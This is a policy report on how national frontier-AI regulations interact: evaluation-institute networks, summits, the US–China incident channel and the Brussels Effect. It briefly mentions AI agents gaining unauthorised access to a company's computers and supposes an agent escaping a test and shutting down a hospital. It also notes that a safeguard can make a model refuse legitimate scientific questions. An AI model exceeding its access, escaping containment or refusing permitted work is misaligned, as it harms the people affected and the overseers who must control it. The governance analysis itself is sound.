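# How National Rules for Frontier AI Interact Across Borders

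## What it means for national AI rules to interact

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments have begun to regulate the companies that develop these models, and nearly all of that regulation is national or, in the European Union's case, regional. But a company can train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others, so its failures can affect people whose governments had no part in testing it. National rules interact when one government's rule, or the lack of one, changes what another government writes into law or can enforce.

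Companies in the United States and China develop most of these models. In 2024, 64.5% of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as "notable" came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A thousand citations is enough for a model to count as notable, so the split among frontier models may be more lopsided. A small number of models underlie products in health care, finance and education that together affect billions of people. A flaw in one of those models appears in every product that relies on it, wherever the product is sold.

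Regulators fall into a few groups. The EU has a binding statute, the AI Act. China's government exerts strong control over its AI firms and has followed a consistent policy since its 2017 development plan. In the United States, the federal government has moved since 2025 towards steering the whole AI industry, citing the race with China, while California and New York have passed their own AI laws, and the tension between federal and state government is unresolved. The AI middle powers, jurisdictions that have influence in AI markets or diplomacy but host no frontier model developer, tend to favour multilateral harmonisation and non-binding rules. This summary follows *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) by CERRE, a European think tank whose project was supported by Amazon and Microsoft, among others. CERRE uses "middle powers" a little more loosely, for Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore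 and others, and acknowledges that the group is not uniform.

### Why governments coordinate, and why they hesitate

Bengio and colleagues give four reasons for coordinating internationally. An AI system built in one country may cause harm in another. Firms may relocate to escape strict rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. Countries differ widely in their capacity to govern AI. And incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

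The argument from cross-border harm is the strongest of these, because it follows from how companies sell their models. The relocation argument is weaker. If a law applies to anyone who sells in a market, a firm that moves its headquarters is still bound by it unless it also stops selling there. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that avoids this objection, in which a country with lighter rules may gain a competitive edge and other countries loosen theirs to keep up. The paper presents this as a risk and gives no evidence that it has happened.

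Finance gives a rough idea of what incompatible standards can cost. Financial institutions believe that differences between national rules cost them 5 to 10% of annual turnover, with smaller firms the worst hit, according to *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, a guide for regulators from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The figure reflects perceptions rather than measured costs, and the costs for AI companies may differ.

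Coordination also has drawbacks. It limits sovereignty and leaves governments less room to fit rules to local institutions and to experiment, and negotiations among governments with different priorities can take a long time. The loss of experiments deserves more weight than it usually gets, because there is still little evidence on which risk-management practices work. Some current rules identify frontier models by a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers questions. If a threshold needs to change as a result, a government can amend its own, but forty governments that had fixed one by treaty would have to reopen the treaty.

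*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues for many overlapping forums, on the grounds that they act as natural experiments and do not all fail at once. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have instead called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The paper's model is the internet, which no central body governs. It acknowledges that the internet also spread harmful information and needed security added afterwards, which is a serious admission for anyone worried about severe risks from AI.

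The OECD has also found that shared science, problems that no single government can solve, and strong commercial incentives help cooperation succeed. Cooperation is easier between economies of different sizes, where it is obvious who makes the rules and who takes them, and harder on politically sensitive matters. Frontier AI is clearly a problem that no single government can solve, but most of the other conditions are unfavorable. The science of testing models is immature, and the two countries with most of the developers are large rivals that both treat the technology as strategic.

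### Four modes of interaction

In **horizontal coordination**, governments or their agencies align their actions as equals, and each keeps its power to decide. In **upward delegation**, states give an international or supranational body a task such as monitoring, setting standards, interpreting rules or enforcing them. In **downward modification**, a state changes the scope, strength or timing of a shared rule when putting it into its own law or practice. In **diffusion**, one jurisdiction's rule spreads to others through copying, learning or market pressure, without an agreement.

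Official announcements may call any of these interactions "cooperation". A more reliable way to tell them apart is to check who decides before and after the interaction, whose written rules change, and what happens to someone who breaks the rule.

| Mode | Who decides, before and after | What text changes | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal coordination | Each government, before and after | A joint statement, memorandum or treaty; national law only where a government chooses | Protest or withdrawal of cooperation; legal claims if the text is a treaty |
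| Upward delegation | Each government before; the body after, within its mandate | The body's mandate, then the standards or rulings it issues | Anything from published criticism to a binding penalty, depending on the mandate |
| Downward modification | The parties together before; a national legislature or regulator after | The national statute or guidance, which departs from the shared text | National penalties for companies; for the state, whatever the shared text provides, which may be nothing |
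| Diffusion | The adopting government or company throughout | The adopter's law or internal policy; the original stays as it was | Only what the adopter's own law provides |

*The Concept of International Delegation*, a legal study, defines delegation as a grant of authority by states. A network of government testing institutes can have a shared secretariat and regular meetings and still be a form of horizontal coordination, so long as every member can ignore a joint finding. Once states authorise the secretariat to publish findings without their approval, they have delegated authority to it, even if it cannot punish anyone.

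### Obligation, precision and delegation

The way a rule arrived is a poor guide to how strongly it constrains behaviour. Lawyers mainly distinguish hard law, which is legally binding, from soft law, meaning guidance, codes and commitments that are not. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces that distinction with three measures. Two of its authors, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, also applied them to the choice between hard and soft law.

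*Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. It ranges from an unconditional duty to an express denial of any intent to be bound. Treaties with escape clauses and treaties in which states agree only to "endeavor" to do something fall in between.

*Precision* is how clearly a rule specifies the conduct it requires. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is much more precise than "do not drive recklessly." The least precise rules are so vague that nobody can tell whether a given act complies.

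*Delegation* is the authority given to third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It ranges from courts with binding jurisdiction and central enforcement down to a forum where states only bargain.

How binding an agreement is, how precise it is and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on European security, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. *The Concept of International Delegation* shows why adding the three scores into one total would mislead. High precision counts towards legalization, but it may go with low delegation because a detailed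 text leaves a third party little to decide.

The effect of vague wording also depends on who interprets it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is imprecise, and American courts have decided case by case what it prohibits. Most international rules have no such court, so the states bound by a vague rule interpret it themselves. Similarly, a duty on developers to take "appropriate" safety measures could become strict if a regulator had the power to decide what counts as appropriate, but otherwise each developer would judge its own compliance.

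The scale has two limits when applied to AI. First, it measures how a rule is designed, not how strict it is or whether anyone complies, so a precise, binding and well-policed rule may still require very little. Second, it was made for obligations between states, whereas frontier AI rules mostly apply to companies. An international text that binds no government can become binding on companies once a legislature copies it into a statute, so the international text and the statute need separate grades.

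Soft law also has advantages. APEC, the forum of Pacific-rim economies, lists low cost, the chance to build trust, easy exit and the freedom to change one's own policy without asking the other side. Abbott and colleagues find softer forms where norms are contested and governments guard their autonomy, which fairly describes AI. Soft commitments sometimes harden with time, as supporters often point out, but not always. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but very general convention and acquired precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. But the legal strength of the whaling regime stayed about the same for decades, and international rules on exchange rates grew weaker.

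### Where the modes sit on the OECD's range

The OECD defines international regulatory cooperation as any agreement or organisational arrangement, formal or informal, through which countries cooperate in designing, monitoring, enforcing or reviewing regulation. Open Data Institute researchers describe the OECD's typology as a spectrum of 11 categories. It runs from dialogue and informal exchange of information, the lightest forms, to integration and harmonisation through supranational or joint institutions, the heaviest. The EU is the standard example of the heaviest forms. Heavier forms remove more friction for companies but become harder to achieve as more countries join.

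On this spectrum, horizontal coordination ranges from informal talks between officials, through memoranda of understanding, to mutual recognition, where each side keeps its own rule and accepts the other's tests or approvals. Much of this work happens in networks of regulators rather than between foreign ministries, and one OECD study gathered information on 144 such networks. Upward delegation ranges from joint institutions to supranational ones. The OECD's stocktaking report, *International Regulatory Co-operation*, reports a shift from complete harmonisation towards flexible options such as mutual recognition.

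Diffusion fits less neatly into a broader OECD definition, which counts steps that a country takes unilaterally. A government that voluntarily adopts a foreign rule fits at the unilateral end, but a company that applies one country's rule worldwide falls outside the definition because no government has acted. Downward modification has no place of its own either, because it can follow any shared rule, light or heavy.

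The OECD warns against treating these approaches as mutually exclusive. On air pollution, for example, countries simultaneously adopt international standards unilaterally, exchange data under bilateral memoranda and take part in multilateral programmes.

### One duty under each mode

Several jurisdictions have recently created frameworks for reporting AI incidents, and it is too early to know how useful they will be. A hypothetical example shows how such a reporting duty changes from one mode of interaction to another. Country A requires developers to tell its regulator within three days when a model causes a death or a major cyberattack. A model developed in country A then causes one of these harms in country B.

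Under horizontal coordination, the two regulators sign a memorandum and promise to pass on reports that concern the other, using a common form. A's regulator still decides what counts as serious. If it holds back a report, B can protest or stop sending its own reports. The developer risks a fine only under A's statute. The memorandum would score low on obligation and delegation and possibly high on precision, because forms can be very exact.

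In upward delegation, a country hands some of its authority over AI to an international body. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an internationally recognised system of risk categories and points to the IAEA's scale for nuclear and radiological events as a model. A country would give up little authority to a body that only rated the incidents governments sent it. It would give up more if the body could also demand a report from developers and fine them for failing to provide one, since the country used to make those decisions itself.

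Country C illustrates downward modification. It agreed with A and B to the three-day rule, but its statute allows thirty days, leaves out cyberattacks and exempts models that a developer uses only in-house. C's ministers can truthfully announce a law on AI incidents, and the gap becomes clear when someone compares the statute with the agreement.

Rules can diffuse from one country to another without their governments meeting. Country D copies A's definition of an incident because its officials are short of time and A's text already exists. The developer has set up a reporting procedure for A, and it sends the same reports to country E, which has no such law, because a single procedure is cheaper to run. D and E receive the same information as long as the developer keeps reporting. If it stops, D's regulator can fine it, but E's can only ask it to resume.

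### Convergence is a separate question

Convergence is the growing similarity of rules over time, while cooperation is something governments do together. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists indicators of cooperation: cooperation agreements, notices of joint investigations, membership of the network of AI safety institutes, and joint evaluations of models. A country could do well on all of them and still have a law unlike any other country's.

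*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that national laws need not be identical, as long as companies can carry models, services and compliance work from one jurisdiction to another. Chemicals regulation offers a working precedent in the OECD's arrangement for the mutual acceptance of data. Governments rely on one another's safety tests, but each decides for itself how to regulate a substance. The reduced testing and shared tools save more than €309 million a year. The arrangement depends on common test methods, which AI regulators would first have to agree on.

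Rules can also become similar without any contact between the governments that write them. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. A few jurisdictions have started to turn these practices into legal requirements. Two legislatures that draw on the same company documents will produce similar statutes, even if neither copied the other. Similarity alone is therefore weak evidence of influence, and dates, drafting records and borrowed phrases are better evidence.

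It also matters in which respects rules are similar. Countries A and C both use the term "serious incident" and both put a reporting duty into a statute, so their rules match in wording and in form. But the duties differ, because one country allows three days to report and the other allows thirty. The rules may also differ in force, meaning whether they bind, on whom, and whether a body exists that can punish a breach. The OECD notes that, in the experience of the Canada–US Regulatory Cooperation Council, friction can persist even between countries with closely aligned objectives and rules because their enforcement procedures diverge.

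## Coordination between governments as equals

The most detailed coordination on frontier AI takes place between evaluation institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Britain announced the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, founded soon afterwards, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institutes have staff who can run tests, which foreign ministries generally lack, and they can work together without a treaty.

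### A network for testing models

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the network's first chair. China, whose government has authority over the second-largest group of developers, is not a member.

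Shortly before the founding meeting in San Francisco, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised the members to choose urgent work that suited the institutes' skills and benefited from collaboration. It particularly recommended seeking consensus on companies' safety frameworks. The members began with the more basic question of whether institutes that test the same model get the same answer.

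Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test and finished it in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released four months earlier and that anyone could download and run. The tasks covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model makes claims that the text it was given does not support. The US government's summary focused more on the testing than on the scores, and reported that small differences in method, and in the techniques that make a model run more efficiently, could change the results.

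The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of about 20%. An institute that allows five attempts and counts any success will record 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who saw only the figures would think they described two different models. Scoring rules can also change results, for example when a program marks a right answer wrong because the model wrote a full sentence instead of a single letter. Very large models are expensive to run, and an operator can cut the cost by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which may slightly alter its answers.

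Singapore led a second exercise in February 2025. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The institutes graded the responses with both human reviewers and a language model. Both the safeguards and the grading worked better in some languages than in others. This gives a country like Kenya a practical reason to take part, because a test in English is poor evidence of how a model behaves in Kiswahili.

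A third exercise, in mid-2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing websites or running code. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants were again more interested in how to test models than in ranking them. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member of the network except the United States, which is a significant gap because most of the leading developers of frontier AI are American.

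In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and linked the network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI. Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

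The new name is to some extent a retreat, because members can measure a model without promising to act on the result. But it probably also made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. The United States remains a member, and NIST, its standards agency, which houses CAISI, announced the network's first list of agreed practices for automated testing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The list came out of the San Diego workshops, which AISI summarised in February 2026 along with the questions members had left open.

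The network completed its first full best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, when members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. It is meant for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes what it covers:

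- how to define what an evaluation should find out, and choose benchmarks to match
- how to keep results comparable, both in the settings under which a model produces answers and in the criteria for scoring them
- how to improve "capability elicitation", the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on the task in question
- how to run the tests and track the results, including what to log and how to find common bugs.

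This advice addresses the problem that the first joint test exposed, but it applies only to the simplest kind of testing. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* covers automated evaluations that use existing tests. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results, evaluating agents, red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave) or human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone carry out a task.

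Much of the evidence about severe risks comes from these methods. A multiple-choice test can measure a model's knowledge of virology, but not whether the model helps a novice get further in a laboratory. The members plan to agree on further practices, especially for agents.

### From a shared method to a government decision

The network can affect what a developer releases only if its members agree on a method, an institute tests the model, other governments receive the results, and at least one of those governments acts on them.

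The members have now started work on the method. Institutes are not required to follow the July document, and nobody audits whether they do. This is a minor weakness, because institutes that want to compare results have their own reasons to use the same settings.

Testing is harder, because an institute needs access to the model. Britain and the United States have relied on voluntary agreements with developers, which a developer could refuse to renew. Institutes are also short of staff, time and computing power. France's institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with these limits to establish first which decision a test will inform, who will make that decision and what result would change the next step. They can then run quick tests and go deeper only where they find a signal. This advice is sensible but hard to follow if the evaluator's government has no decision to make.

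In its contribution to the network's work, Singapore's institute notes that testing a model alone may miss how the whole system behaves, because companies sell systems that add tools, filters and instructions to the model. If a company sells different versions in different countries, a result from one country may be of limited use in another, even when both institutes followed the same method.

Openness and security conflict when governments exchange results. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their findings, except for sensitive material such as test questions on biological weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful attempts to get around safeguards. Publishing that material could help attackers, and developers might train future models on the test questions. But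 a foreign regulator would most want to check those sensitive findings. Governments therefore need a confidential way to share them, and a network of ten members with different intelligence relationships is not obviously suited to that.

Most members have no legal power to block a model's release or make the developer alter it. The clearest exception is the EU, where the AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Elsewhere, an institute can tell the developer what it found, and a government can warn the public or decline to buy the product, but the developer decides whether to release or change the model.

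OpenAI and Anthropic have described fixing weaknesses that the British and American institutes reported to them, and a private warning before release may do more good than a fine a year later. A warning works when the developer agrees that the problem is serious and has time to fix it. If the developer disagrees, or a competitor is about to launch, the network can do nothing more.

### Bilateral agreements and mutual recognition

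Pairs of institutes can share more than the whole network can. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 that provided for joint tests and staff exchanges. Their institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published joint reports on both in late 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development. The institutes did not approve or reject either release, because they had no authority to do so.

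Britain made similar agreements with Canada and Singapore in 2024, and the EU's AI Office made one with Singapore. They provide for sharing research and information and leave each side free to run its own tests and draw its own conclusions.

No government is publicly known to accept another country's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own. Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating tests and would let small countries benefit from the work of large institutes. The OECD's arrangement for chemicals depends on common test methods and on national inspectors, who check that laboratories follow shared principles of good practice. The network has begun to write common test methods for AI but has no comparable inspectors.

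A more basic obstacle is that most governments do not require any test before a frontier model goes on sale, so they have no domestic test that a foreign evaluation could replace. Mutual recognition will matter only if several countries make testing compulsory. By then, each may have written its own method into law, which would make recognition harder to negotiate.

The AI Act has one narrow opening, which allows assessment bodies in other countries to check "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants, if their country has an agreement with the EU. This route does not cover general-purpose models as such, which fall under separate rules that the Commission enforces itself.

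Governments can also rely on one another informally. Officials in a country without its own institute can read a British test report and act on it without any agreement. But they cannot demand the underlying data or ask for a test of the risks that most concern their own country.

### What the summits produced

Political leaders have coordinated separately through a series of international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England. Later summits have had broader invitation lists and focused less on frontier risks.

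| Summit | What governments signed | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | A declaration on frontier AI risks, by 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participating government publicly refused | An international scientific report on AI safety; the first evaluation institutes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | A leaders' declaration by ten countries and the EU; a ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU | China took part in the ministerial talks but did not sign | The network of institutes; no agreed risk thresholds |
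| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, by about 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The United States and Britain | New funding for public-interest AI; little on frontier safety |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on sharing the benefits of AI, by nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | None of the main AI powers | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and knowledge |

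The Bletchley Declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or through deliberate misuse. Getting both the United States and China to sign it was an achievement, but it did not require governments to act on the risk.

The ministers in Seoul came closest to a shared rule. They agreed to work towards thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and they intended to develop proposals before the Paris summit. Such thresholds could have given national regulators a common trigger for action. But the Paris summit, where the French hosts had broadened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and public-interest applications, produced none. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, and their refusals looked alike in the news coverage, but their reasons differed. US Vice President JD Vance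 used his speech to warn against excessive regulation, while Britain said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security.

The New Delhi declaration received more signatures than any before it, but this is weak evidence of how much governments agreed on. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and his government still signed the declaration. These positions were consistent because the declaration was voluntary and created nothing he would have called governance.

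The most durable results of the summit series are the scientific report, now the *International AI Safety Report*, and the institutes. The safety commitments that companies made in Seoul have also continued to influence national law. None of these required many governments to sign a text. A few governments had to provide money and staff, and the summits gave them a deadline for having something to announce. This is the best argument for continuing the summits, and it suggests judging them by the projects governments launch there rather than by the number of signatories.

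### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have dealt with each other on AI mostly outside these forums. They held official talks in Geneva in May 2024, which ended without a joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. The presidents then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September their governments announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a continuing dialogue on the risks and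 benefits of AI.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except in two places. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The White House said that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the State Council said "in November 2026".

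Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying it respected the American wording but continuing to use its own. The disagreement is harmless as long as both terms mean AI in general. It could become a problem if one side later claimed that an incident involved ordinary AI and therefore fell outside a channel for superintelligence.

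The governments also differ on the dialogue's role in global AI governance. Asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China has also proposed a new international AI organisation. The Trump administration has shown no interest in either option and treats the dialogue as a matter between two powers.

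Neither announcement settled how the channel would work. The White House gave no starting date, and the governments have not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that required major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. OpenAI's agents had gained such access to an American company's computers in July. Melanie Sisson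 of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

### Whether the November exchange took place

Bessent gave a fuller account of the American plans on 10 November, before a trip to China for the third Trump–Xi meeting of the year. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the dialogue to include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he confirmed that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that he made no commitment to slow AI development.

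Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulation for safety and would work together on reasonable rules. The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports both his remarks and a statement from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which called for closer communication and for keeping AI under human control but did not mention joint rules.

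The two governments' accounts also differed on military AI. Bessent said the day after the meeting that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision, which would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned only human control of AI in general and no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would have to decide, for instance, which operations count as major and whether a commander must approve each strike or only the whole operation.

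The Shenzhen meeting fell within the November deadline, but it was a summit between presidents, not a session of the dialogue. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the session and were preparing it through their trade talks. There is no public confirmation that the session took place. UDN also described the September agreement as a promise to meet again in the fourth quarter, so a December meeting would meet the deadline UDN reported but miss the one in the official texts.

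### What a narrow channel is worth

One argument for the channel is that it includes the two governments with most of the developers. An arrangement between them covers more of the risk than a declaration by ninety governments that leaves their conduct unchanged. The channel could also help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and shut down a hospital in China, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers. China would have less reason to retaliate if American officials could explain within hours what had happened and how to stop it. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on this kind of accident.

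Each of the two governments has a selfish reason to want the other's warnings, so a channel between them can work without shared values or similar laws. Triolo expects that it could stay useful in periods of high tension. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, says that even a dialogue with few results could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

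The objection to the published agreement is that neither government has promised to do anything in particular. The agreement scores low throughout on Abbott and colleagues' scale. It contains no duty to report an incident, no definition of one and no provision for a third party to settle disputes about whether a government should have reported one. It also lacks a common form, which even the hypothetical memorandum between countries A and B had.

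Governments also have strong reasons to stay silent when an incident occurs. A report may reveal what a secret model can do or which computer systems are vulnerable, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information. Military hotlines between Washington and Beijing have failed because one side would not talk. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined.

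The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it takes place within the trade talks. A breakdown over tariffs or chips could end it, even though the risk of an AI accident would be unchanged. Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and China threatened countermeasures. The two countries' trade truce expires in January 2027. McGuire suggested that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

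Others want the dialogue to go further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks much closer to regulation, and Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices could be a start. But it would also require each government to impose duties on its own companies while competing with the other for the lead in AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

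The critics are right about the current agreement, but most of its defects would be fairly easy to fix. Washington and Beijing could name the officials who answer the calls, list a few types of incident and set a time limit for the first message without slowing their companies down or revealing how their models work. They would also need the domestic reporting systems to learn of incidents themselves, and those would take longer to set up.

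## How one country's rules shape another's without agreement

Diffusion, the spread of a rule without an agreement, can happen in three ways. A company may apply one country's rule to all its customers, a legislature may copy another's statute, or several legislatures may require a practice that companies already follow.

### The Brussels Effect

The best-known theory of market pressure is the Brussels Effect, named by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The EU has a large, rich market and tends to regulate strictly, so its product rules often govern products sold elsewhere. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, distinguishes two versions of the effect. In the de facto version, companies adopt the EU rule for their whole business. In the de jure version, other legislatures use the EU statute as a template. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, had both effects. Apple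 and Google extended its standards to their global markets, and lawmakers in California and Brazil drew on it for their own privacy laws.

Phone chargers are a simpler case. After the EU required USB-C connectors, Apple put them on every iPhone starting with the iPhone 15, although it could have kept its own connector outside Europe. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold add in *AI regulation* that no other government had a strong preference for Apple's old connector, so nothing prevented Apple from switching worldwide.

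Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both versions from the EU applying its own law to foreign companies. That law still leaves an American developer free to offer something different in Canada.

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* sets out the conditions for a Brussels Effect. The EU needs a large market and the capacity to design and impose its rules. The rules must be strict enough that a company meeting them will probably satisfy other governments too. Regulation must not greatly reduce demand for the product. Finally, the product must be non-divisible, meaning the company cannot easily sell one version in the EU and another elsewhere. Most of the argument about AI concerns this last condition.

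### When a company applies the strict rule everywhere

Suppose a developer sells a model in a market with a strict rule and in several markets without one. Meeting the rule in the strict market costs it an amount C whatever it does elsewhere. If it keeps separate versions, it also pays S, the cost of maintaining them. If it uses one version, it pays M, the cost of meeting the strict rule in the remaining markets, including any sales it loses there. The totals are C + S and C + M, so the developer applies the strict rule everywhere when

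**S > M**

For example, an EU rule might require a detailed risk report on each model. The figures in this example and the next are invented. Keeping a full report for the EU and a short one for everyone else costs €1 million a year (S), mostly for staff who track which customers and regulators receive which version. Supplying the full report everywhere would cost €4 million (M), because lawyers would have to review it in each country and competitors could learn from it. Because S is smaller than M, the developer supplies the full report only in the EU.

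A rule might instead require developers to train a model not to help anyone make a dangerous virus. Training, testing and hosting a second version without this safeguard would cost €60 million (S). Selling the safer version everywhere would lose €15 million in business (M), mainly from scientists whose legitimate questions it refuses. S is now larger than M, so the developer sells the safer version everywhere, and customers outside the EU get it even though their governments never asked for it.

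These results could easily change. If the refusals drove away €80 million of business, the developer would build the second model. Alternatively, it might put the safeguard in a separate filter that screens requests before they reach the model. An operator can switch such a filter on or off by country at very little cost, so S might fall to €2 million. The same safeguard is therefore much easier to divide when developers add it after training than when they train it into the model.

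The developer can also keep its product out of the strict market, in which case the rule does not spread through that product. It sells there only if its profit in that market, before the cost of the rule, exceeds C plus the smaller of S and M. Lancieri and colleagues report that Apple and Meta chose not to release their latest AI models in Europe, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

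### Is compliance with AI rules divisible?

Joel Christoph, a technology fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI developers can confine most of their compliance to the market that requires it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument. Companies rebuilt their storage and data-processing systems to comply with the GDPR, and afterwards they had no economic reason to maintain weaker systems elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and change only the accompanying documents. European customers get full risk assessments and disclosures, while others get the minimum that their own law demands. Offering both versions costs little because the developer has already paid to build the model, which is the main expense.

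Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. Rules on reducing their risks may eventually require changes to the model itself, and EU requirements could then affect practice worldwide if the EU specifies them early enough.

M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research programme, had taken a different view in October 2025. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argued that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the whole model rather than to the products built on it. Adapting a model for each market would be expensive, so the code would become the global baseline for the companies that signed it.

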